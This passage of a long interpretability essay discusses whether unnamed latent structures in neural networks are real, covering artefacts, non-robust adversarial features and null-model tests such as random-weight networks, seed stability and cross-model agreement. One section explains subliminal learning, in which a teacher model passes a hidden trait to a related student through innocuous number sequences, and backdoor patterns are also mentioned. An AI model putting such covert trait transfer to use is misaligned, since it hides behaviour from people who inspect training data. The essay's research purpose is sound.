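Counting bits doesn't settle the matter either, because the length of a definition depends on which words you start with. "Grue" looks complicated to us because its definition mentions a time. Someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" (blue before t, green after) would need the longer definition for "green", which they would have to define as grue before t and bleen after it. Mentioning a time also doesn't disqualify a concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* gives the example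 of occurring within 30 milliseconds of the big bang, which can appear in good hypotheses in cosmology.

Goodman's own answer was entrenchment, meaning that people should prefer "green" because they have used it in so many past predictions. On a strict reading, a property that nobody has named could never be projectible, however reliable it was, because it has no record of past use.

W. V. Quine defended "green" differently, arguing that evolution gave people a sense of similarity that picks out properties useful for survival. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, points out that this is a reason to trust familiar properties but no reason to think unfamiliar ones can't be projected. Quine even expected mature sciences to outgrow this inborn sense. If Buckner is right, people can come to trust an unnamed property the same way as any other, by finding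 that it continues to hold in new cases.

Goodman also found a problem with grouping things by similarity that matters when looking for clusters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* describes his criticism of Rudolf Carnap, who tried to recover properties such as colours solely from which experiences resemble each other. If one card is green and black, another is black and red, and a third is red and green, each pair shares a colour, so Carnap's method groups all three, even though no colour appears on every card. Similarly, the lease, the recipe and the chess aside could lie close together because each pair shares something different, even if all three have nothing in common.

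The method can also miss a property. If green never appears without black, the method finds the group of black cards but no separate group for green. A sparse autoencoder could similarly learn one latent for "black" and another for "black and green together", but none for green.

### Four grades

Dennett's criterion shows that a pattern can be real without a name, and Goodman's riddle shows why it also has to hold up in new data. Neither determines what the pattern is good for, or what it is about. It helps to separate four claims that someone might make by calling a structure in a latent space real:

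1. It recurs. It appears in new data and survives comparison with a suitable null model.
2. It predicts. Knowing where an activation falls helps someone to predict something else of interest.
3. The model uses it. Changing it in the activations changes the model's output in a way that fits its supposed role.
4. It is true of the world. It corresponds to a property of things outside the model, which someone could in principle check without the model.

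To count as real, a structure must at least recur in new data. Suppose the toy cluster does consist of 32-token excerpts. As long as the same script cuts up the texts, new excerpts will keep landing there, but we will learn nothing from the cluster about leases, recipes or chess. An engineer debugging the script might still care about it, so whether a structure predicts anything "of interest" depends on who is asking.

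A structure can predict a network's output without the network using it. Suppose a layer stores the same number in coordinates 1 and 2, and the rest of the network reads only coordinate 1. Coordinate 2 then predicts the output as well as coordinate 1 does, but changing it has no effect. Dennett suggests in a footnote that finding a predictive pattern of the kind he discusses, such as a pattern in people's behaviour, already means finding a causal power. The duplicate coordinate shows that this doesn't hold for every pattern in a network.

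A model could use the structure of astrology even though astrology is false. Representing star signs would help a language model trained on horoscopes predict how the next sentence describes someone's character. Changing the representation from Leo to Virgo would change the text in the expected way. The structure would be true of horoscopes, which are part of the world, but not of people born in August. Dennett similarly points out that people have got rich by selling astrology's patterns, but nobody has by betting on them.

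These grades aren't strictly ordered. If the duplicated number in the earlier example tracks whether a lease is enforceable, coordinate 2 is true of the world even though the model never uses it. Any claim that a structure is true has to include what it is true of.

### Artefacts

Some structures recur and predict well but are artefacts of the instrument that recorded or processed the data. Buckner thinks that people who argue about strange patterns in neural networks too often consider only signal and noise, and forget artefacts. In a latent space, an artefact is a stable pattern produced by the architecture, the training run or the analysis method rather than by what the data are about.

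A lens flare in a photograph is an artefact. It reliably shows where the light sources are and how bright they are, but nobody standing in the scene would see a row of glowing discs in the air. Buckner also gives an example from his own vision. When he lived in Germany, one forest on his cycling route regularly gave him a migraine aura, a jagged blind spot that spreads across the visual field, probably because of the sunlight flickering through the trees. He had no auras elsewhere in the country, so having one perfectly predicted that he was in that forest. But the aura wasn't a feature of the forest, and stopping it with medicine would not have changed the trees.

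Mathematical methods produce artefacts too. A Fourier series approximates a signal as a sum of smooth waves. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots by about 9% of the jump. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower, but no finite number removes it. The sum's values there are wrong, but the overshoot still shows where the jump is.

Another example in Dennett's paper is closer to sparse autoencoders. He started with a frame in which black dots thinned out gradually on either side of five centres, then repeatedly applied a simple contrast enhancer. The result looked much like the bars in his first set of frames, but the enhancer had created the sharp edges. A sparse autoencoder has to describe each activation with a few entries from a list, so it could likewise turn gradual variation into what look like separate concepts.

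Scientists can use artefacts once they know what causes them. The overshoot can help them locate a jump, as long as they don't mistake its height for the signal's. Buckner adds that whether something counts as an artefact depends on the purpose. J. J. Abrams wanted the lens flares in his *Star Trek* film, so they weren't unwanted by-products there. Asking what a pattern carries information about is often more useful than asking whether it is an artefact. The aura carried information about flickering light and Buckner's visual cortex, so a neurologist could have studied it.

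### Classifiers trained on labels that look wrong

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a network misclassifies it, often by a change too small for a person to notice. After one such change, a network labelled a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Researchers at first mostly treated these errors as flaws in the networks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that many of the errors come from patterns that help to classify images correctly.

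They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E is the average over the data. A useful feature is robust if it stays useful when an adversary makes the worst allowed change δ to each image:

E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

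A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. A feature can be both very useful and very fragile, as an invented example shows. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, here between 0 and 1. Suppose each number is on average 0.005 above a baseline in one class and 0.005 below it in the other, with independent random variation of 0.1 (one standard deviation). A single number is almost useless for telling the classes apart. But the sum of all the differences from the baseline averages +15.4 or −15.4, with a standard deviation of 5.5, so its sign gives the right class 99.7% of the time. An adversary who shifts every number by 0.01 towards the other class, a change nobody would see, swaps these two averages and makes the feature wrong 99.7% of the time.

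Ilyas and colleagues tested whether ordinary photographs contain such features. They did the following:

1. They trained a classifier on normal images with correct labels.
2. For each training image, they picked a target class, then altered the image very slightly so that this classifier assigned it to the target class.
3. They labelled the altered image with the target class. To a person, the new training set looked like a collection of labelling errors, such as a frog marked "ship".
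4. They trained a new classifier on this set alone and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

They picked the target class at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other. Under such a rule, every frog might become a "ship" and every ship a "horse". They used CIFAR-10, an image collection with ten classes, and a restricted version of ImageNet, a larger collection.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet images |
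|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target classes set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule version gives lower accuracy than the random-target version but stronger evidence. With random targets, the alterations can add a little visible content from the target class, as the researcher Gabriel Goh found. With the fixed rule, visible content points to the wrong answer, so a classifier that had learned only what frogs look like would call test frogs "ships" and score close to zero. The 43.7% must therefore come mostly from patterns that people don't see.

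Eric Wallace objected that this is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another. The first classifier was trained on correct labels, and the second learned from it through the alterations. Ilyas and colleagues agreed, but replied that the second classifier could only have learned this way through non-robust features. Five other architectures could also learn from the fixed-rule set, so the features aren't specific to the first network. The architectures that learned more from the set were also more easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network.

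Not every adversarial example works this way. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that fool one network, but another network learns nothing useful from them. A later paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), names superposition as the cause in its title. If interference between a network's features causes some of these errors, those errors come from how the network stores information and needn't correspond to any pattern in the photographs.

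Non-robust features meet the first three grades because they recur in unseen images, predict the correct label, and change the classifier's output when altered. The dispute is about whether they are true of the world.

### Alien perception or lens flare

Buckner accepts that the features are more than noise, but thinks they could still be artefacts. They could also be like the colours of some birds' plumage. Many animals have four types of colour-detecting cell where most people have three, and feathers that look dull to a person can have striking contrasts for a bird. Those contrasts belong to the feathers even though people can't see them, so a feature isn't an artefact just because people can't perceive it.

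Buckner suggests three ways to find out. Researchers could work out which choices of architecture and training produce which features, as they did with the checkerboard patterns that early image generators left in their pictures. They could also use very different methods on the same data and give more credence to features that all the methods find. Finally, they could intervene on the thing being studied. If changing a feature of a protein reliably changed how it folded, the feature would hardly be an artefact, although he thinks that requiring this of every science may be too strict. Editing an activation shows only that the model uses a feature, so the third and fourth grades need different evidence.

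Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, applied something like the second suggestion. They used supervised classifiers to build one set of images that contained only robust features and another that contained only non-robust ones. Then they trained networks on each set in four ways:

- supervised learning, where the network learns to predict the labels
- contrastive learning, where it learns to match different versions of the same image
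- masked image modelling, where it fills in missing patches
- diffusion, where it removes added noise

After training, Li and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to each network's activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust features had a ratio of 0.645 with supervised learning but only 0.141 with diffusion. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in training images so that a network will associate it with a class.

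They also found that adversarial examples made for one supervised network often fooled supervised networks with other architectures, but rarely fooled networks trained in a different way, even when the architecture was the same. Checking a feature only across architectures would therefore have given a misleadingly strong result. Buckner had anticipated this difficulty, noting that comparing methods works only if researchers know which differences between them matter.

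Their results don't show that the features are absent from the world, though. The features that Ilyas and colleagues studied predicted the labels of unaltered photographs, which a planted backdoor pattern can't do. Three of the four training methods also never use the labels. A network that fills in missing patches gains little from a faint pattern spread over thousands of numbers, so it may not learn the pattern. A tiny letter on a banknote that identifies the printing works could fail the same test, although the letter is really there and anyone can check it with a magnifying glass.

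The success on normal test images is also limited evidence, because those images come from the same collection as the training images. If people tend to photograph frogs from close up and ships from far away, the two kinds of photograph may differ in subtle patterns of blur. A classifier could use that difference on every test image without learning anything about frogs. The evidence therefore shows that non-robust features are patterns in these collections of photographs, but not whether they reflect anything about frogs themselves. Photographs taken in a different way would test that better.

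Some apparently alien features may also be familiar ones mixed with noise. Goh described "containments", which mix a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. For example, a feature that combines "furry" with irrelevant noise is useful because of the fur and fragile because of the noise. Ilyas and colleagues say that such mixtures can't explain their results, because classifiers trained on them wouldn't have worked on normal images. But such a mixture could still explain why a particular latent is hard to label.

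### A trait hidden in numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger case in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up. Researchers prompt a language model, the teacher, to have a trait such as an obsession with cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers like "845, 778, 982". They then train a second model, the student, on the results, which never mention cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats, with answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

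Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and models of the GPT-4.1 class, and also showed it in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in another open model, Gemma-3-4B-it. The effect depends on the teacher and the student having started as the same model or as closely related ones.

A toy calculation shows why that could matter. Suppose a model has two adjustable weights, a and b, which both start at 0. Its output on number prompts is a + b, and its preference for cats is b. The teacher is a copy in which b is 1, so its output on number prompts is also 1. A student that starts with both weights at 0 is trained only to match that output. Training moves both weights equally, to (0.5, 0.5), so the student's preference for cats rises to 0.5. If a student from a different family has an output of a − b on number prompts, the same training moves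 it to (0.5, −0.5), and its preference for cats, still given by b, falls to −0.5.

The same reasoning works with any number of weights. Let Δ be a small change that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let J be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on the outputs used for training. If the student learns by reducing its squared error, its first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that step and Δ is then proportional to

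Δ·(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖²

This can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the training data are about. The argument fails if the two models start from different places, because J is then no longer the same for both. The argument is also only an approximation, and it doesn't directly cover the cat experiment, where a prompt produced the trait without changing the teacher's weights. It would still apply if the prompt affected the numbers in much the same way as a small change in the weights.

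The title of the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. If that is right, the transfer depends on how the student is trained as well as which model it started from.

By Dennett's criterion, whether the number sequences contain a real pattern depends on what the describer already has. Someone with a copy of the starting model may be able to specify the numbers more briefly as "what this model writes when told to love cats" than with a description that leaves out the cats. Anyone else would have to include the model in the description. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has about 7 billion weights, or about 112 billion bits at 16 bits per weight, so that description would be shorter than the bit map only if the collection of numbers were enormous.

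The structure recurs, since new sequences from the same kind of teacher can pass on the trait. It also predicts how a related student will behave after training. It has a causal effect through training, which is different from a model using a feature while it processes an input. But the numbers contain no information about cats, only about the teacher, in a form that related models pick up during training and other models mostly don't. Subliminal learning is therefore evidence of real structure in a family of models, but not of unnamed structure in the world.

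Networks with other architectures, by contrast, could learn non-robust features from the altered images, and those features helped them classify photographs that the first network had never altered. The photographs themselves must therefore contain patterns that these different networks can all use. If the lease cluster appeared only in models descended from one base model, it would look more like the cat numbers. If it also appeared in models with separate starting points and different training tasks, it would be more likely to come from the texts, though it could still reflect how someone collected or split them.

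## Tests that separate structure from noise without naming it

To find out whether the lease, recipe and chess texts cluster for a reason, researchers compare the cluster with a null model, which is a case built to lack the structure in question, such as shuffled data or a network with random weights. If the null model produces an equally good cluster, the original cluster is weak evidence of real structure. The tests below all work without a label, but they use different null models, so a structure can pass one and fail another.

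### Eigenvalues and random matrices

One basic check is whether activations vary more along some direction than noise would. Researchers compute the activations' covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the activations along the corresponding eigenvector.

Suppose the activations are pure noise, with 1,000 independent coordinates that each have a variance of 1. The true variance is then 1 in every direction. In a sample of 10,000 activations, however, the eigenvalues spread out, because the calculation picks the directions along which that sample happens to vary most and least. For d dimensions and n samples, both large, the Marchenko-Pastur law gives the range:

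(1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))²

With d/n = 0.1, the range is 0.47 to 1.73. Noise of this kind almost never produces an eigenvalue much above 1.73, so an eigenvalue of 2.2 means the coordinates are dependent or have unequal variances.

An eigenvalue below the edge doesn't rule out structure. If the true variance is 1 + s along one direction and 1 everywhere else, that direction's eigenvalue rises above the edge only when s is greater than √(d/n), about 0.32 here. The eigenvalue is then close to (1 + s)(1 + d/(n·s)), which is 2.2 when s is 1. When s is 0.2, the eigenvalue can't be distinguished from noise.

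This is a serious weakness when looking for rare structure. Suppose one text in 1,000 belongs to a cluster that lies 10 standard deviations from the other texts along some direction. The cluster adds only about 0.001 × 10² = 0.1 to the variance, so the test misses it, even though someone who already knew the direction could pick out nearly every text in the cluster. Researchers would need 100,000 samples to lower the threshold to 0.1.

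Real activations also break the law's assumptions. Their coordinates have unequal variances, and tokens from the same text are not independent samples. In an extreme case, a set of 10,000 activations might consist of 1,000 activations repeated ten times each. Its covariance matrix would be the same as for the 1,000 alone, which puts the edge at 4. An eigenvalue of 3 would then be noise, but anyone using 1.73, the edge for 10,000 independent samples, would mistake it for structure.

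Researchers can instead shuffle each coordinate separately across the texts and recompute the eigenvalues. Shuffling preserves each coordinate's distribution but destroys the correlations between coordinates. Activations from almost any network will pass this test easily, because text is full of correlations. Passing therefore shows that the activations have some structure, but not whether the network learned it.

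### Networks with random weights

A network with random weights has the same architecture as a trained one and can process the same text, but it has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared SAEs trained on both kinds. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

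- the trained model
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a control, in which the trained model received a fresh random vector each time a token occurred

They trained SAEs on 100 million tokens, with 64 latents for each coordinate of the activation and 32 latents active at a time. They then sampled 100 latents per SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B describe them, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing, where a model checks whether the right tokens are marked.

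In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored worse than the trained ones. A sample of 100 latents could miss a modest difference, but there was clearly no large one. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of random networks about as well as those of trained ones.

In one random network, a latent was most active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". In another, a latent responded to "trainers", whether the text was about coaches, simulators or running shoes. This can happen because a token has the same embedding every time it occurs, even if the embedding is random. The control had no such consistent embeddings. Random layers scramble this information without erasing it. If an input is x = Dz, where z has only a few non-zero entries,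 multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z. This changes the directions but not the entries of z, so an SAE can still find them.

Heap and colleagues found that they could separate trained models from random ones by measuring the entropy of each latent's activity across different tokens. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones. Only the trained models had latents that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

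So a good description of a latent is not evidence that training produced it. But a latent that also appears in a random network isn't necessarily noise, since the token "Stark" does recur in English text. If the lease, recipe and chess texts also clustered in random networks, the likely explanation would be shared tokens or how the data was split.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists other null models that take little compute to build. Researchers can randomise one block of layers to test whether the structure depends on that block. They can also use a partly trained copy of the model to find out when the structure appears during training. Randomly rotating the activations preserves the distances between them, so it tests whether a finding depends on individual neurons.

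### Repetition across seeds

An SAE starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They then paired the latents of two SAEs so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They counted a latent as shared if both its detecting weights and its direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

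Chance alone would almost never produce such a match. Activations in Pythia 160M, one of the models tested, have 768 dimensions. Among 32,768 random directions in that space, the closest to any given direction would typically have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.15.

Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two with about 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. The overlap increased with longer training and decreased with more latents.

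Some of the unmatched latents were still easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on detection. The latent it was paired with in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, and the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.1. So a latent that appears in only one run may track something real that the other runs divided up differently or left out.

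In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each latent of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. About 8% were still unstable after training on 10 billion tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that some SAE features fail to reappear from run to run because several sets of directions can describe the same part of the space, just as two surveyors can lay different grid lines over one field and both produce a correct map. They tested this on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. The SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but the ones in the plane reappeared only about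 a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, too, the unstable latents from one run spanned much the same subspace as those from another. But by Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, that subspace had about 60% as many dimensions as the whole space. A random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of the squared length of a typical vector, so some of the overlap is expected by chance.

Repetition can also mislead in the other direction, because a very repeatable method isn't necessarily more accurate. Computing the eigenvectors of the same data twice gives the same answer, even if the data are noise. Among SAEs, an older design had almost no unstable latents (0.3%), but it accounted for 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the main design.

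When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but the descriptions could still score well. Stability therefore distinguished the random network from the trained one when description scores did not. But all the runs used the same activations, so the lease cluster could reappear with every seed even if it existed only because its excerpts were 32 tokens long.

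### Agreement between models

Structure shared by two models with different training and architectures is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Huh and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as models become more capable, their representations converge, even if one model processes images and the other text. To measure this, researchers can give one model 1,024 pictures and the other their captions. They then find each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model's latent space and count how many appear in both lists, which requires no labels.

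Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can get higher similarity scores because of their width and depth, regardless of what they have learned. In measures that compare the similarities between all pairs of items, the score for two unrelated sets of activations rises roughly in line with d/n, so models with wider layers look more alike. The neighbour count is much less affected, because chance agreement is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours, or about 1% here. Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, so their best score will be higher by chance than that of two models with 4 layers each.

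Gröger and colleagues correct for both with a permutation test:

1. They shuffle which caption goes with which picture, using the same shuffle for every layer.
2. They recompute all the layer scores and keep the highest.
3. They repeat this many times and find the threshold τ that only 5% of the results exceed.
4. They convert the real score s into max(0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ)).

If the real score is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the calibrated score is 0.2. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Linear CKA, a widely used measure of overall similarity, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' capability before calibration and 0.45 afterwards. The neighbour count's correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or on the overall shape of the space.

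*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argued that this comparison mixed up two differences, because the neighbour count is local and ignores exact distances, whereas the overall measures are global and depend on numerical values. The researchers built a global measure that also ignores exact distances. For each model, they connected all n items with the shortest possible network of n − 1 links (a minimum spanning tree), then counted the links that appeared in both models' trees. After calibration, this agreement also generally rose with capability.

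The measure is partly local, because a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up more than half of the tree. Some of the agreement that You and colleagues found could therefore be the same local agreement that Gröger and colleagues had already measured.

You and colleagues also tested agreement on distances. They gave each shared link a weight that depends on its rescaled lengths a and b in the two models:

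weight = exp(−|log(a/b)| / τ)

Here τ sets the tolerance. A link that is 10% longer in one model than in the other gets a weight of 0.91 when τ is 1 and 0.00007 when τ is 0.01. Lowering τ to 0.0001, where even a 1% difference counts as complete disagreement, reduced agreement and flattened its rise with capability. That result rules out near-identical distances, but two models could still roughly agree on distances.

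In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha and colleagues trained a system to translate text embeddings from one model's space into another's without any matched pairs of texts. This would be very hard if the two spaces had nothing in common.

Neither translation nor a permutation test shows where the common structure comes from. Shuffling the captions destroys every connection between the two sets, so a pattern passes the permutation test if both models picked it up for any reason. Two models trained on the same web pages may have both learned a regularity in the world, or a habit of the people who wrote those pages. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* cites 2022 work by Conwell and colleagues, who found that training data play a large role in alignment. A better test would compare models trained on separate collections, ideally from different sources and languages,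 using texts that neither model had seen.

These scores also describe whole spaces, so two models could agree on most neighbours even if only one of them had a direction for the lease cluster. To test a single direction, researchers can try to predict its values from the other model's activations.

### Agreement with brains

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, ran a test of this kind on more than 200,000 directions in vision networks. They took the eigenvectors of each layer's activations on 72,128 photographs, so they didn't choose the directions for their meaning. They then gave each direction two scores, using 872 other photographs. Universality measured how well a weighted sum of another network's activations predicted the direction's values, taking the median over all the other networks. Brain similarity measured how well brain scans of eight people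 looking at the same photographs predicted those values. Both scores are correlations on photographs held out from the fitting.

Chen and Bonner compared networks that differed in their starting weights, their architecture, or the task they were trained on. In all three sets, most directions scored near zero on both universality and brain similarity, while a small group scored high on both. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.61 to 0.68. Directions with high variance tend to be both more universal and easier to predict, and when Chen and Bonner controlled for this, the correlation fell to between 0.29 and 0.40. Keeping only a network's most universal directions, fewer than ten of them, barely changed its overall similarity to the brain.

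Twenty untrained networks served as the null model. They also had shared directions, because photographs produce regular patterns even in random filters. The correlation between universality and brain similarity was 0.84, higher than in the trained networks, but the shared directions had much lower brain similarity. Looking only at the correlation would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion.

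*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 162 models. Models with more universal dimensions better predicted activity in a visual area of the macaque brain (r = 0.74) and people's judgments about images (r = 0.76).

Agreement with a brain makes it less likely that a direction is an artefact of artificial networks, but disagreement is much weaker evidence that it is one. Non-robust features, for example, would probably fail this test because people can't see them. The directions that pass are also likely to be the easiest for people to name, since a human visual system already responds to them. The test is therefore poorly suited to finding structure that people don't perceive, though it can confirm structure that they perceive but have never put into words.

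There may be a lot of unnamed structure. Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, studied brain scans of people who had each seen about 10,000 photographs, most of them several times. They found directions using one set of photographs, then used other photographs to measure how much the responses to separate viewings varied together along each direction. Ordinary eigenvalues would have mixed the brain's response to a photograph with noise in the scan. With their method, the expected result would be zero if brain activity didn't depend on the photograph, so they didn't need a Marchenko-Pastur edge as a noise threshold.

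The variance fell steadily over nearly four orders of magnitude in the number of dimensions, with no point where structure gave way to noise. In one person it fell roughly as rank to the power −1.6, which would make the variance of the thousandth dimension about 1/63,000 of the first. Gauthaman and colleagues compared the results with 5,000 random shufflings of the photographs. Over much of the range, the real signal was about ten times larger than the upper limits of the shuffled results. When they rotated one person's responses to line up with another's, they found that the two people shared many of the dimensions.

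The weakest dimensions were detected by averaging over large groups of them, so the evidence is that a group of dimensions carries information about photographs, not that any particular one does. Looking at the dimensions one at a time could miss structure that is detectable in the group, whether or not that structure has a label.

### Intervention

All these tests look for patterns in activations, so they can't show whether the model uses a pattern. To test this, researchers steer the model along the direction and compare its next-token probabilities before and after. They can measure the total change in these probabilities without knowing what the direction means.

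A large enough push in any direction will change the output, so the size of the effect means little by itself. The usual control is to add random directions of the same length. If K random directions are tested and m of them have at least as large an effect, then

p = (1 + m)/(K + 1)

With 999 random directions, the smallest possible value is 0.001.

Random directions can be too weak a control, however, because they lie almost entirely outside the few dimensions along which activations vary. Later layers may hardly respond to them, yet respond to nearly any change that resembles a normal one. A fairer control is the difference between two randomly chosen real activations, rescaled to the length of the lease direction. If the lease direction doesn't have a larger effect than these differences, the model may be responding to it only as it would to any ordinary variation.

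When researchers compare the effects of removing different groups of latents, they need to match the groups by how often their latents are active. Gerasimov and colleagues found that their unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones, so they removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Even so, removing the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. This suggests that stable latents contribute more to the model's performance, although unstable ones could still be important in rare texts that have little effect on an average.

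A model may use a direction even when intervening on it has no visible effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that networks often have several pathways that can produce the same behaviour, so one can compensate when researchers block another. It also cites studies in which causal methods produced explanations for random networks, so a large effect on the output isn't enough to establish what a direction is for. Researchers would also need to find that the effect is consistent across new texts.

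### Testing many latents at once

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers were demonstrating that false results like these can appear when an analysis tests a very large number of spots without correcting for the number of tests. According to *Go Figure* (2025), many readers have misunderstood the study because its only figure showed the uncorrected results.

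If an analyst tests 100,000 latents at a threshold of p = 0.01 and none of them has real structure, about 1,000 will still pass. If 200 do have real structure and the test detects 80% of them, the analyst gets 160 true hits and about 998 false ones, so only about 14% of the hits are true.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0000001. A permutation test would need at least 10 million shuffles per latent to produce a p-value that small, and the correction would also reject many real latents. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict because it controls the expected share of hits that are false, instead of the chance of getting even one false hit.

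Testing the hits again on new data is often easier. If the analyst retests all 1,158 at the same threshold, about 10 of the false hits and 128 of the real ones will pass, so 93% of the remaining latents are real. This works only if the new data are independent of the old, so the analyst should use a different script to cut up the texts.

Correcting for the number of tests also can't fix an unsuitable null model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports results from BERT, a language model, with random weights. Some directions in its layers correlated at p < 0.05 with whether a film review was positive or negative. Correction should remove these. But a random network keeps some information about the words in a review, so a classifier trained on its activations can do better than chance. This effect is real, so correction can't be relied on to remove it. Only a comparison with the random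 network shows that the language model's training didn't cause it.

### One direction through all the tests

Suppose an SAE with 100,000 latents has one that responds to the lease, the recipe and the chess aside. An analyst who can't say what they have in common could proceed as follows:

1. **Fix the claim.** Save the direction and choose the value above which a text counts as part of the cluster. Set a pass mark for each later step, and record how many latents were examined before this one was chosen.
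2. **Collect new texts.** Use different sources and cut the texts into excerpts of 32, 64 and 128 tokens. If only the 32-token excerpts land in the cluster, the length probably explains it.
3. **Shuffle.** Compare the share of new texts in the cluster with the share after shuffling each coordinate across texts. For a rare cluster, this is more sensitive than an eigenvalue.
4. **Randomise the weights.** Run the texts through several random networks that keep the trained embeddings, and try to predict the direction's values from their activations. If this works as well as predicting them from another trained model, the tokens alone may explain the cluster.
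5. **Change the seed.** Train about 20 more SAEs. If the latent doesn't come back, check whether a small group of latents spans the same subspace each time, and if so, test the subspace instead.
6. **Try other models.** Predict the direction's values from models trained on separate data, and compare the results with shuffled pairings. Brain recordings can be added if people have read the same texts in a scanner. A failure at this step limits the claim to one model or family of models.
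7. **Intervene.** Add the direction to the activations for new texts, and compare the effect with that of 999 differences between real activations, all rescaled to the same length.
8. **Confirm.** Repeat the steps that produced the evidence on texts that played no part in any earlier choice. With 999 controls, no p-value can be small enough for a Bonferroni correction over 100,000 latents, so this step has to do that work.

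The number of new texts this test needs depends mostly on how rare the cluster is. If one text in 1,000 belongs to it, the analyst needs about 200,000 new texts to find 200 examples. A brain study the size of Chen and Bonner's, with 872 items, would probably include one example or none.

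## Three things "never named" can mean

If the latent for the lease, the recipe and the chess aside appears with every seed and in unrelated models, and reliably changes what the model writes, then its structure is real. But some human language may still have a name for it. The claim that none does can mean three things, which this table lists from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What would refute it |
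|---|---|
| Nobody has labelled it yet | An accurate label that somebody has already attached to it |
| No single word for it exists | One word for it, in any language |
| No description of usable length exists | A description that lets people pick out new cases |

If the lease, the recipe and the chess text all make an exception to a rule just stated, perhaps no single word covers what they share. But the eight-word phrase "makes an exception to a rule just stated" is a usable description of it.

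### No label yet

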